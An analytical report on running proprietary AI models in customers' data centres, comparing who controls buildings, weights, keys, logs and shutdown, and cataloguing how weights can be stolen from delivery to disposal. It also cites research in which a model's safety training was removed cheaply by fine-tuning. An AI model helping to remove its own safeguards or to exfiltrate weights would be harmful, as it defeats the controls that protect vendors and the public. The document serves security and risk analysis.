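# Proprietary AI models on customers' infrastructure: who bears the risk of theft and misuse

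## What the vendor and the customer control in each kind of deployment

The developer of a proprietary AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, keeps the model itself private and sells the use of it. Customers normally send questions or documents over a network to machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, and receive answers back. Some organisations cannot or will not send their documents out, so developers have begun to place models inside those organisations' own buildings. Google announced in April 2025 that Gemini would run there (Shirodkar, 2025). Claude followed on 2 December 2026 through AI Factories, which Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets up and runs in a customer's data centre, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). OpenAI's models are becoming available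 by the same route, as Business Quarter reported in *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

A model can be in the customer's building while someone else operates it, so location alone is weak evidence of who could steal the model or stop its misuse.

### The model and the people around it

The part of a model worth stealing is its *weights*, a large file of numbers set by training. Fairly ordinary software does arithmetic with them. *Inference* means running the model, which uses the weights to generate an output from an input without changing them. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by training the finished model a little further on extra data. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its house style. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or fine-tune the model without asking the developer.

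*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. Some are in the weights, as when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. Others surround the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, lists filters on inputs and outputs, logging, flags for abnormal activity and shutdown. These surrounding safeguards are harder to remove than trained refusals, but they work only where someone runs them. A stolen copy of the weights therefore includes only the trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, cites work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had released for download, with less than $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed such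 protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, so keeping the weights private is not a complete defence.

Four parties have a stake in a deployment. The *vendor* developed the model and owns the rights to it. The *customer* pays to use it. The *operator* administers the machines the model runs on, and may be the vendor, a cloud company or the customer. The *outsiders* signed no agreement about the model, and include account holders whose files a bank feeds to it and people whom a criminal could use it to harm.

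Customers can easily overlook which company operates a model when the model and the billing are the same. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares two ways to buy Claude through AWS, which bills the customer in both cases. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from several vendors, AWS operates the inference infrastructure and processes the prompts. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic does both, and AWS handles login and billing.

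### Six things that someone must hold

Comparing these arrangements requires looking separately at who controls the building, the machines, the system's operation, the encryption keys, the usage logs, and the ability to update the model or switch it off.

Whoever controls the building decides who can get to the machines and open them. Owning the machines doesn't necessarily determine who manages the platform. Google's customers can buy the Nvidia systems that run Gemini on their sites, yet Shirodkar still describes the platform as fully managed.

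The operator's role matters more, because an operator can install software, start and stop jobs and, on ordinary hardware, read what is in memory. AWS promises an exception to the last of these in *AI Factories*, which says that "no one, including AWS" can reach the customer's workloads. Google sells two versions of its on-site system, which differ in who can operate them, and offers Gemini on both. In the connected version, Google manages the hardware in the customer's data centre, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. The air-gapped version needs no link to an outside network, and the customer can "host, control, and manage" the infrastructure itself, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

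There are two sets of encryption keys, one for the customer's data and one for the model's weights. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, its general division of duties with customers, the customer chooses how to encrypt its own data. A vendor can deliver the weights encrypted and withhold the key, in which case the customer has the file but cannot run the model. To run it, a machine in the customer's building has to decrypt the weights, and from then on they are only as safe as that machine.

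Usage logs record what people asked the model and what it answered. In a hosted service, both the operator and the customer can keep them. AWS's CloudTrail tool captures requests to Claude Platform on AWS and can optionally log individual inference calls, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude Platform into AWS accounts*. A vendor that runs the machines may still have very little to look at if it has agreed to *zero data retention*, which means it does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. In an AI Factory, the vendor does not see the prompts and answers at all, because Amazon rules out any access to customer content by model providers.

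The power to update a model or switch it off matters to both sides. The vendor wants to be able to correct a dangerous flaw everywhere at once, while a customer that has built its work on the model wants it to stay available. In *Claude on-premises*, a German analysis of the AWS offer, Cornelißen (2026) points out that AWS and Anthropic decide which models an AI Factory gets and when, and that the customer has no say if the vendor withdraws a model or a government bans its export. In the air-gapped Google system, however, software arrives on a portable drive, so a correction presumably waits until someone on the customer's side carries it in.

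*Usage control* is the vendor's power to see, restrict, correct or end the use of its model. To see use, the vendor needs logs. To restrict it, the vendor must operate the model itself or have an operator who follows its instructions. To correct or end it, the vendor must be able to update the model and switch it off. The building where the model runs matters little for usage control, but a great deal for theft.

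| | Hosted service | Vendor-operated on-site system | Customer-operated licensed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Vendor or cloud company | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs a copy |
| Machines | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or its partner, or the customer if it bought them | Customer | Whoever runs a copy |
| Operator's role | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or its partner | Customer | Whoever runs a copy |
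| Keys to the weights | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor or its partner | Customer, unless the vendor withholds them and special hardware does the decrypting | None needed, as the weights are public |
| Usage logs | Operator, and the customer for its own requests | Customer, plus whatever it agrees to share | Customer | Whoever runs a copy, if they keep any |
| Power to update or switch off | Vendor, together with any cloud company | Vendor and its partner | Customer in practice; the vendor may have a contractual right | Each holder for their own copy, nobody for all copies |

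The entries describe the usual case, and a contract or hardware can change several of them. The entry on keys for AI Factories is partly inferred. Cornelißen looked for a statement on who owns the weights there and didn't find one, or any suggestion that a customer may take them away.

The customer-operated licensed model, which counts as *user-controlled deployment*, is the least familiar column. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an illustrative scale of seven levels of access, with no level between fine-tuning through the vendor's interface and weights that anyone may download. The scale therefore omits closed weights on one customer's machines, although such deployments exist. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), which documents a family of fairly small models, sets out three channels: open weights for the low tier, a managed service with central safety controls, and,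 in selected cases, a licence to self-host the model. Applicants for that licence must pass a review of their deployment, security and policies. Such a review lets the vendor choose who holds the weights, but does not let it see what the holder does with them afterwards.

### Why banks, hospitals and governments want the model on site

Privacy is the main reason customers want models on their own infrastructure. In *Position*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), researchers at three Chinese universities, name financial institutions, healthcare organisations and government agencies as the users whose needs existing options don't meet. They accept that vendors' fine-tuning services encrypt sensitive data and comply with strict privacy rules, but the customer still has to trust the vendor. Amazon notes that the law in some countries requires certain data to stay on the premises, whether or not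 the customer trusts the vendor. Zero data retention does not fully resolve the concern either. Cornelißen quotes the technology site The Register, which called it "a promise rather than a technical barrier".

Customers also have motives that have less to do with the law. Google Cloud quotes the chief executive of Samsung SDS, who wanted to analyse factory data without the delay of sending it to the cloud and back, and to keep control over the company's intellectual property.

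An organisation can already keep all its data on its own servers by running an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download. Deploying a proprietary model on site is attractive because the customer gets the same privacy while using a model that the vendor would not release to the public.

### The claim that on-site deployment moves risk to the vendor

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Huang and colleagues write that on-site deployment eases customers' privacy concerns but shifts the risk to vendors, who "lose control over model usage" and become more exposed to theft and misuse.

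*Theft* is obtaining the weights, or a working copy of the model's abilities, without permission. A thief can make a working copy by *distillation*, which is training another model on the first model's outputs until it acquires similar abilities. This can be done through an ordinary account, without access to the weights. *Misuse* is use of the model to cause harm, by the customer, by someone inside its systems or by a thief. Theft often leads to misuse, but either can happen alone. For example, a competitor might steal weights to sell a cheap, harmless chatbot, or a bank clerk might write fraudulent emails with a model that the bank has licensed.

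In the same paper's abstract, by contrast, on-site deployment "mitigates misuse risks". The two statements are compatible because they have different baselines. A model on the customer's machines is more exposed than a hosted one, since the weights have left the vendor's premises and requests no longer pass through the vendor's filters and monitors. It is still more contained than a model with open weights, because the vendor chooses its customers and only authorised users get access.

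The comparison with open-weight models may not be very reassuring, however, because it assumes that the vendor would otherwise have published the model. Huang and colleagues themselves explain that fear of misuse discourages vendors from publishing their best models. For a leading proprietary model, the realistic alternatives are a hosted service or no sale to that customer, and an on-site copy adds exposure compared with either. If a customer that gets no sale turns to someone else's open-weight model, some risk of misuse exists whatever the vendor decides. The risk that a deployment adds beyond a stated alternative is called *marginal risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which applies this idea to open-weight releases, warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over time.

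Huang and colleagues use "on-premises deployment" to mean closed models on infrastructure that the *user* controls, so their claim that vendors "lose control over model usage" only partly applies to an AI Factory. Anthropic cannot read the prompts there, but its partner runs the machines, and the two companies can still change or withdraw the model.

The paper supports this sentence by citing Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), not with a measurement. Its own experiments test how well an attacker can copy a model when a few of its layers stay hidden, so they provide evidence about theft but not about how often misuse occurs.

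### Three meanings of bearing the risk

Deploying a model on the customer's infrastructure removes the customer's risk that its data will leak and increases the vendor's risk of losing its model. These are separate risks and need not be equal in size, so "shifts the risk" is misleading because it suggests that a single risk passes from one party to the other. The word "bears" is also ambiguous, since the party that bears a risk may be the one that would suffer the loss, the one that can prevent it, or the one that must pay for it.

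Suppose a technician at a bank copies the weights of a licensed model and sells them, and the buyer uses the model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients are harmed most. The vendor is also harmed, because a secret that was expensive to develop is now for sale, while the bank might lose only some of its reputation.

The bank had the best chance of preventing the theft because it hired the technician and ran the machines. The vendor could have withheld the keys, insisted on better hardware or turned the bank down. The hospital could have protected its own computers better, but it had no influence over the weights and probably did not know that the bank had them.

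A third question is who pays, which depends on the contract between the bank and the vendor, liability law and insurance. The hospital is not a party to that contract. Cloud companies publish divisions of duties. Under AWS's model, the customer looks after its data and access permissions, while AWS looks after the infrastructure. These divisions assign the work of prevention, but a party that neglects its share will not necessarily compensate everyone who was hurt.

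A company has less reason to spend on security when others would bear part of the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their models pose, so they leave the rest out of their calculations. Similarly, a bank that guards a vendor's model weights has reason to spend only up to its own share of the loss, which could be small without a strict contract.

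When these meanings are separated, the claim by Huang and colleagues is right in a narrower sense than its wording suggests. The vendor risks losing the weights whether or not a customer hosts them on site. But when the customer operates the machines, much of the work of protecting the weights falls to the customer, for which they are not the main thing to protect.

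## How proprietary models are run in customers' buildings today

An AWS AI Factory puts a proprietary model in the customer's building. The customer provides the room, but AWS tells prospective buyers that only AWS staff may operate the infrastructure and services in it.

AWS had been selling AI Factories for a year before Claude became available in them. AWS (2025) aimed the launch at governments and companies that already had data-centre space and power but did not want to spend years building the rest. Oracle, HPE, Dell and others were selling similar systems, according to TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure*. In December 2026, it became possible to run two of the best-known closed models inside such a system.

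### What the customer supplies and what AWS installs

The customer supplies floor space, electricity and cooling. It does not have to own the building, because AWS also installs AI Factories in space that the customer leases from a co-location provider, a company that rents out space in its data centre. The provider may then also have staff close to the machines, although it has no part in the AI contract.

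AWS supplies the rest, including networking, storage and accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic that AI models need), which can be its own Trainium chips or Nvidia's. AWS estimates that set-up takes about three to six months after the customer hands over a finished data centre. A customer that handed one over on the day Amazon announced Claude could expect to start between March and June 2027, though one that already had an AI Factory might get the model sooner.

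Matt Garman, the head of AWS, compared an AI Factory to a private AWS *region*. A region is a group of AWS data centres in one part of the world, and customers normally choose which region does their computing. A company can divide its AI Factory among business units with separate accounts. Several organisations can also share one if the customer designates them as a "trusted community". Amazon gives the example of government agencies in a national AI programme.

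When a site is shared, "customer" can mean the company that controls the building or the organisations that send requests to the model. AWS is building an AI Factory for Humain, a Saudi company. In a statement published by AWS, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the factory is meant to serve local and global demand for computing. He does not mention Claude. But on a site like that, the company that controls the building and the organisations that send the requests might not know each other, and a vendor that wants to know who is using its model would have to identify those organisations as well.

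### What happens to a request

Suppose a loan officer at a bank with an AI Factory asks Claude to summarise a credit file. The bank's software sends the request to Amazon Bedrock through the same programming interface as in the public cloud, so a bank that already builds on AWS needs few changes to its applications. AWS's access system checks the request against the permissions the bank's administrators have set.

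The request can travel from the bank's network to the AI Factory over a private connection that AWS sets up on site, without crossing the public internet. Bedrock's inference software then runs the model on the accelerators in the building and returns the summary. The credit file, the question and the answer stay on the premises, and AWS designed its Nitro hardware to stop even its own staff from reading them in memory.

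The vendor has no part in any of these steps. AWS says customers also do not need to negotiate a separate contract with each model's developer. Because Anthropic deals with the bank through AWS, any condition it wants to impose on the bank's use of Claude will probably have to be included in AWS's terms or software.

According to Cornelißen's report on Amazon's announcement, customers can also set Claude Code, which writes software, and Claude Cowork, which does office work, to use the model in their own AI Factory. For a company that does not let its source code leave the building, this may matter more than having a chatbot.

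Some products with similar names put agent software, rather than the model, on the customer's site. An *agent* is a program that lets a model carry out a chain of actions, such as opening files and running code. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) introduced a private test version of software for running agents in a customer's own cloud or building. Cornelißen describes it as a middle way in which customers choose the model themselves. Amazon announced another product, Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, together with on-site Claude. According to KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), Bedrock runs the agent in AWS's cloud and stores its memory, while the agent's tools and code stay in the customer's AWS account. An agent can thus work inside a company's network while the model directing it runs elsewhere, in which case there are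 no weights in the company's building to steal.

### The link to an AWS region

Cloud engineers distinguish the *data plane*, which does the work on the customer's data, from the *control plane*, which creates, configures and supervises the systems that do the work. An AI Factory's data plane is on site, where models are both trained and run. Business Quarter reports that the installation remains tied to a "parent" region in AWS's public cloud for management.

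An administrator at the bank logs in to the ordinary AWS console for the parent region, where the AI Factory appears next to AWS's own data centres, and decides which accounts may use it. AWS's global network connects the site to the region, so the bank's applications can also use databases and other services that run in the region.

Integration with AWS services in the parent region is the main way data could leave the building by design. AWS promises that the data plane stays inside the AI Factory "unless you explicitly choose to integrate" with services in the region, such as the storage service Amazon S3. If the bank's developers keep credit files in S3 in the parent region, the files are outside the building even though Claude reads them inside it. The promise is about where the model runs, so a customer under a strict data law still has to check every service its applications call.

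The network link also affects who controls the system. Cornelißen found no description from AWS or Anthropic of an AI Factory running without any network connection, so it is unclear whether Claude would keep answering if somebody cut the link. A customer that fears a foreign government might order AWS to withdraw the service cannot assume that the machines on its premises would keep working.

Cornelißen raises a legal version of the same worry. AWS and Anthropic are American companies, and the CLOUD Act, a US law, can give American authorities access to data that an American company controls, wherever the data is stored. AWS says it has no technical means of reading what its customers process in an AI Factory. If that is right, AWS may have little to hand over, but how far the law reaches in such a case is a legal question that neither company addressed in its announcement.

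The vendor, by contrast, finds the link reassuring, because AWS can administer the system remotely and the model stays in an environment that AWS maintains to the same standards as its regions. This dependence on AWS troubles a government customer, but it is a large part of what makes the arrangement safe enough for Anthropic to accept.

### Anthropic's conditions and the choice of models

Amazon's statement that AWS "meets the security requirements set by Anthropic" does not specify those requirements, which could cover the hardware, the building, the staff or all of these. Amazon is also describing its own performance. Still, Anthropic had to agree before its model could go into anyone's building, and it had not allowed this before, so its consent gives the claim some support.

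Amazon says that Nitro v7, the latest generation of its isolation hardware, helped persuade Anthropic, according to a Ukrainian account of the launch (Сизов, 2026, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*). This suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to rely only on AWS's promise to keep its staff honest.

Customers can run Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku on site, but access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on general sale, depends on the country. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, describes Fable as available in a limited number of regions. The restriction could come from export rules, a shortage of suitable chips or concern about theft, so it doesn't prove that Anthropic is worried about theft. It does show that Anthropic can offer a customer models on site while withholding Fable.

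Less information is public about OpenAI's models. AWS advertises them alongside Claude, with inference "running entirely within your own data center", but does not list them individually in that description. Business Quarter adds that availability will vary by geography. On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was offering developers Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock, and giving eligible AWS customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. However, a model available on Bedrock in the public cloud may not be available on Bedrock in an AI Factory, and the difference would matter a good deal for a model built to find weaknesses in software.

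Amazon names three organisations that are "looking to" bring Claude on site: Akbank (a Turkish bank), Forlex (a Brazilian company that makes software for law firms) and Petrobras (Brazil's state-controlled oil company). Press reports have gone further. Wheatley, for example, writes that Akbank "is using" AI Factories and Claude on its premises for customer support and risk management. Amazon's more cautious wording is the better guide, because Amazon would have every reason to advertise a working installation. Forlex's technology chief, Daniel Bichuetti, likewise calls AI Factories "a natural next step", which suggests that Forlex is still planning to use them.

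As of early December 2026, Claude was on offer for use in customers' own buildings and some buyers were interested, but no customer was publicly confirmed to be running it there. Nobody outside the companies can yet judge from experience how secure the arrangement is.

### Other ways of dividing control

Google did this earlier with Gemini and gives customers more choice over who controls the deployment. In the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, Google keeps control, much as AWS does in an AI Factory. But customers can also operate the air-gapped version themselves, running one of the world's leading closed models on machines that Google cannot reach remotely. This is user-controlled deployment, although Google sells it under nearly the same name as the connected version.

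No foreign company can switch off the air-gapped version over a network, which makes it safer than an AI Factory for a government worried about a remote shutdown. But Google can't change the model remotely either, so it could not quickly correct Gemini there if it discovered that a certain kind of prompt made the model help with a cyberattack.

The models Microsoft offers for local use have mostly been either open-weight or built for narrow tasks. Its Foundry Local software, as introduced in 2025, runs open-weight models such as Microsoft's own Phi and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are already public and don't need protecting from theft. Microsoft also sells closed models for tasks such as transcribing speech and reading documents. These come in *containers*, which are software packages that customers can run on their own machines. Microsoft doesn't receive the recordings or documents,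 but a standard container has to report usage to Microsoft for billing and stops processing requests if it can't do so for long. Approved customers can get a version that works offline under a licence with an expiry date.

These containers give a vendor a kind of off switch even when the vendor doesn't operate the machine. The switch relies on the software to disable itself, so it restrains an ordinary customer better than it would a skilled thief who can alter the software. That weakness is easier to accept in a model that transcribes speech than in one that can write working attack code.

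Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, license general-purpose language models for customers to run themselves. When Mistral launched its closed Medium 3 model in May 2025, it said customers could host it on as few as four graphics chips. Cohere's Command A, released in March 2025, needed only two. A bank's own engineers can manage a machine of that size, which helps explain why these companies can offer just a licence, while AWS offers a whole installation.

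However, the two models, both licensed to run on customers' machines, are not equally secret. Cohere let anyone download Command A's weights for non-commercial research and charged for commercial use. Someone who stole a copy from a bank would gain little beyond what was already online, and Cohere would mainly lose a licence fee. Mistral kept Medium 3's weights private at launch, so a thief who copied them from a customer would have obtained weights that were not public, and Mistral had much more to lose than Cohere.

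In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would put one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories would use the model. Los Alamos planned to run Venado on a classified network, which outsiders cannot monitor or enter from the internet. To keep some influence over sensitive uses, OpenAI offered to have researchers with security clearances help review them.

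Formally, OpenAI gave up as much control there as a vendor that licenses its model to a bank. But a laboratory that guards nuclear secrets is likely to protect model weights better than most banks would, and perhaps better than some AI companies do. Who operates the model can therefore matter as much as whether the operator is the vendor.

The table below divides the six holdings among these arrangements.

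| | AWS AI Factory | Google, connected | Google, air-gapped and run by the customer | Microsoft containers | Mistral or Cohere licence | OpenAI at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Customer or its landlord | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer | Laboratory |
| Machines | AWS supplies them | Google, or the customer if it bought them | Customer or Google | Customer | Customer | Laboratory |
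| Operator's role | AWS | Google | Customer | Customer | Customer | Laboratory |
| Keys to the weights | AWS, the vendor or both | Google | Depends on the isolation hardware | Customer can run the model while its licence is valid | Customer, in effect | Laboratory, in effect |
| Usage logs | Customer, with AWS handling at least the management records | Customer, plus whatever it shares with Google | Customer | Customer, with Microsoft receiving billing totals from connected containers | Customer | Laboratory |
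| Power to update or switch off | AWS and the vendor | Google | Customer in practice, using versions that Google supplies | Microsoft, through billing checks and licence expiry | Customer in practice | Laboratory in practice |

Most of the row on keys is inferred from who must be able to run the model, and that row is the least certain part of the table. The entries on logs for Google and Los Alamos are also inferred, based on who manages each system and whether it has an outside connection.

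The arrangements are almost the same in the building row, but in the operator row they fall into two groups, with AWS and Google's connected version in one and everything else in the other. Claude in an AI Factory has more in common with Claude in the public cloud than with a Mistral model in a neighboring server room.

### What buyers and outsiders still do not know

The largest gap concerns the weights. Amazon's announcement and AWS's answers to buyers explain at length how the customer's data is protected, including an option to keep encryption keys outside AWS. They do not explain in similar detail how the weights reach the site, where they are stored when the model is idle, or who holds the keys to them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description would help a thief, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a stolen disk would contain a usable model or only encrypted data.

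Another uncertainty is *telemetry*, the technical data that a system sends back to the company that maintains it. AWS and Amazon make firm promises about prompts and answers, but a record of how many requests each account sent, when, and how long they were contains neither and could still leave the building. Such records could reveal details of a customer's business, such as that its lawyers had suddenly begun working through the night. They could also be one of the few ways for a vendor that cannot read the prompts to detect misuse. KBY Technologies advises buyers to ask AWS in writing which logs and metrics leave the premises and where they go.

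Both AWS and the customer also have to consider who can physically reach the machines. AWS can agree to staff a site only with people of a certain nationality or security clearance, but its staff and the customer's still share a building. KBY suggests that customers settle in advance how to escort AWS's technicians and how to handle work outside office hours. AWS has a similar problem, because the customer's electricians and guards may be near the racks when no AWS employee is.

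AWS sets each customer's price after a joint assessment, based on location, scale, chips and the customer's existing infrastructure. There is no public figure for the minimum commitment, so it is hard to tell how many customers will have an AI Factory, and therefore whether Anthropic's weights will be in a handful of extra buildings or in hundreds. Cornelißen expects the buyers to be large organisations with their own data centres.

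Cornelißen also looked for an independent audit of AWS's claim that its operators have no access, and found none. The bank relies on that claim to keep AWS away from its credit files, and Anthropic presumably relies on the same hardware to keep people away from Claude.

Finally, the public descriptions do not cover what happens when the contract ends. Someone has to remove or erase every device that has held the weights, in a building that AWS does not control, perhaps after a dispute over money or on a government's orders. A customer in a dispute with AWS could refuse to let AWS technicians in. AWS could presumably stop the service from the parent region, but that alone would not recover the disks.

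## How weights can be stolen from a customer's site

Disks left behind when a contract ends are the last chance to steal a model's weights. Earlier chances arise when someone delivers the weights, stores them, loads them into memory, backs them up, or repairs the machines that hold them. When a model runs in the vendor's own data centre, the vendor or its cloud partner guards all of these steps. On a customer's site, the customer always guards some of them, and nearly all of them if it also operates the machines.

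### Attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights. More than 30 experts in security and AI contributed to the analysis. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly to obtain other kinds of secrets.

The 38 attacks fall into nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, breaking the system that controls logins, or bypassing it through a forgotten copy of the weights or a wrong setting. Others involve exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, eavesdropping on networks, getting an intruder into the building, or tampering with equipment before it arrives. The last group relies on people, through bribes, threats or a spy who applies for a job.

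RAND also divides attackers into five classes by their resources and describes a security level (SL) that should usually stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A requirement that matters on a customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights in storage and on untrusted networks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep the weights on servers only, and the keys in a key management system |
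| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Give no third-party service access to the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Use hardware to limit how much data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Hold the weights in special hardware that cannot output them |

RAND lists on-premises deployment, in which "a separate organization runs the model independently", as one of five settings where weights need protection. But security level 3 (SL3), its benchmark for stopping a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 bars all third parties. On a strict reading, a bank that runs a licensed model itself cannot meet SL3, however careful it is.

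AWS is also a third party, but RAND accepts weights on a dedicated cloud network at SL3 and thinks a "boutique" cloud service might meet part of SL4. An AI Factory could therefore plausibly qualify where the bank's own server room would not. At SL5, RAND expects every on-site deployment to use the special hardware, but in 2024 it knew of no such device and considered SL5 out of reach.

RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks, and attackers have become more capable since it wrote them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers were individuals who used Claude to run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. In 2024, RAND estimated that some leading models were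 a terabyte or larger, and counted on their size to make theft slower and easier to notice. More people can now probably attempt attacks that RAND expected only from syndicates, so a site that was safe enough at SL2 in 2024 may need SL3 today.

Vendors have also strengthened their own defences. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a measure RAND recommends. That limit doesn't protect a copy of the weights on a bank's servers unless someone sets up the same limit there.

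### From delivery to disposal

**Delivery.** The weights can arrive over a network or on a storage device. If the weights are encrypted and the key travels separately, a courier or eavesdropper who intercepts them gains little. RAND also recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy, and that no more than 20 people be allowed to make one. A vendor can follow these rules for the copy it sends, but it can't enforce them on a customer who can make more copies.

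A supplier or someone in its warehouse could tamper with a server before the weights are loaded onto it. In an AI Factory, AWS chooses and checks the equipment. A customer that buys its own servers has to do this itself, and it may never have had to protect a purchase from tampering by a foreign intelligence service.

**Storage.** While the model is idle, its weights are stored on disks, where a storage administrator or a hacker with the administrator's stolen login could copy them. In a user-controlled deployment, that administrator works for the customer and can probably get the encryption keys too. In an AWS AI Factory, the customer's staff don't have this access, but AWS's administrators do and need to be monitored.

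The customer or its landlord controls physical access to the machines, even if someone else operates them. RAND warns that an intruder with physical access can usually gain useful access, even to encrypted data, by leaving behind a device that captures a password later. It cites a case in which attackers posing as overnight cleaners planted keystroke recorders at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A vendor whose model runs in a bank depends on how well the bank vets its cleaners, and in a co-location centre it also depends on how the landlord separates tenants. RAND says that SL4 requires at least a separate room for the hardware.

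**Loading and running.** Once an ordinary machine has decrypted the weights to run them, anyone who controls its software, or finds a flaw in it, can copy them. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, possibly including weights. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model is loaded and running.

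Whoever operates the system is also responsible for fixing such flaws quickly. RAND's SL3 benchmark gives an organisation seven days to install critical security updates on the systems that serve users. AWS can install them remotely in an AI Factory. A customer that runs an air-gapped system may take longer, especially if it first tests each update to avoid interrupting its work.

A model's size helps the defender somewhat. A terabyte takes under 15 minutes to copy over a fast office connection of ten gigabits per second. It would take about 285 years over one of the restricted connections RAND suggests, which passes 400 kilobytes an hour. A thief could shorten this by copying the weights at lower precision, since a model still works fairly well at four bits per weight. RAND says that in some designs even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities, so it advises setting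 the connection's speed limit with a large margin.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such limits on outgoing data would interfere with legitimate use. At SL4, RAND suggests allowing no more than about 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. This would allow roughly 34,000 answers of 700 words every day. That might be enough for a bank whose staff only ask questions, but perhaps not for one with agents writing code all night. It would not be enough for a public service with millions of users, so the limit may be easier to apply at a customer's site. But somebody other than the customer would have to control the connection, or the customer's own administrators could remove the limit.

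**Backup.** IT departments copy important files in case of a fire or a failed disk, and each backup of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. People tend to guard backups less carefully than originals. RAND mentions that attackers got Uber's user data from backups in a less secure system, and that a thief took a laptop holding copies of records on 17.5 million American veterans and military personnel.

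In an AI Factory, the customer doesn't need to back up the original weights, because AWS can presumably deliver them again. A customer that operates the model itself has to plan for its own recovery. If it has also fine-tuned the model at some expense, it will want to back up the fine-tuned weights, which contain most of what the vendor wanted to protect. After that, the vendor may not know how many copies exist.

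**Repair.** A technician who replaces a failed part has a good reason to open the machine and may leave with a disk. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to restore it, connect equipment that the rules normally forbid. At SL5, an organisation has to leave the system down rather than break such a rule. A vendor might accept the downtime to protect its most valuable secret, but a hospital that relies on the model to prioritise patients has much less reason to accept it.

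**Disposal.** RAND cites companies that got rid of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them, and calls discarded storage an easy, low-risk opportunity for a thief. If the weights were always encrypted on the disk, destroying the key makes the data left on it useless. A vendor or partner that holds the key can do this without visiting the site. If the customer holds the key, the vendor has to trust the customer's word that every copy is gone.

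Insiders are dangerous throughout, as the experts RAND interviewed generally agreed. RAND quotes an American defence study of employees convicted of taking sensitive information, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. At a bank, those people would be the thief's colleagues, who might know to report someone who looks at too many customer accounts but not someone who takes an interest in the server that runs the chatbot.

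The customer's management or government may also steal the weights. RAND considers attacks that an organisation's own leaders approve, and cites Myanmar, where the army sent armed soldiers into data centres on the day of its 2021 coup. Good locks and loyal staff do not protect against this. Keeping the decryption keys in another country might help, although the machines need them whenever they load the model.

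### The Mistral leak

In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model belonging to Mistral. VentureBeat reported that on or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan.

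People who downloaded the model noticed that it used the same instruction format as Mistral's models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, early tests by users mostly put it level with or ahead of Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published. On one test it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4. Some people guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". *Quantising* a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware.

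Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" but named neither the employee nor the customer. He called the model old and said Mistral had made it in a hurry for a few selected customers by retraining Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model. The files were still online when VentureBeat published its article. Mensch had left a comment where they were posted, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but hadn't demanded their removal.

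Nobody outside Mistral and its customer can check this account, but Mensch had little reason to invent a leak. If he was right, the thief didn't need any of the more advanced attacks in RAND's catalogue, only a job with a customer that had a usable copy. The copy carried a *watermark*, a hidden mark that can help to trace a leaked file. The watermark may have helped Mistral find the source, but it did not prevent the leak, and Mistral could not retrieve the copies others had already downloaded. The leaked copy was quantised, which supports RAND's warning that a thief can make use of a model at reduced precision.

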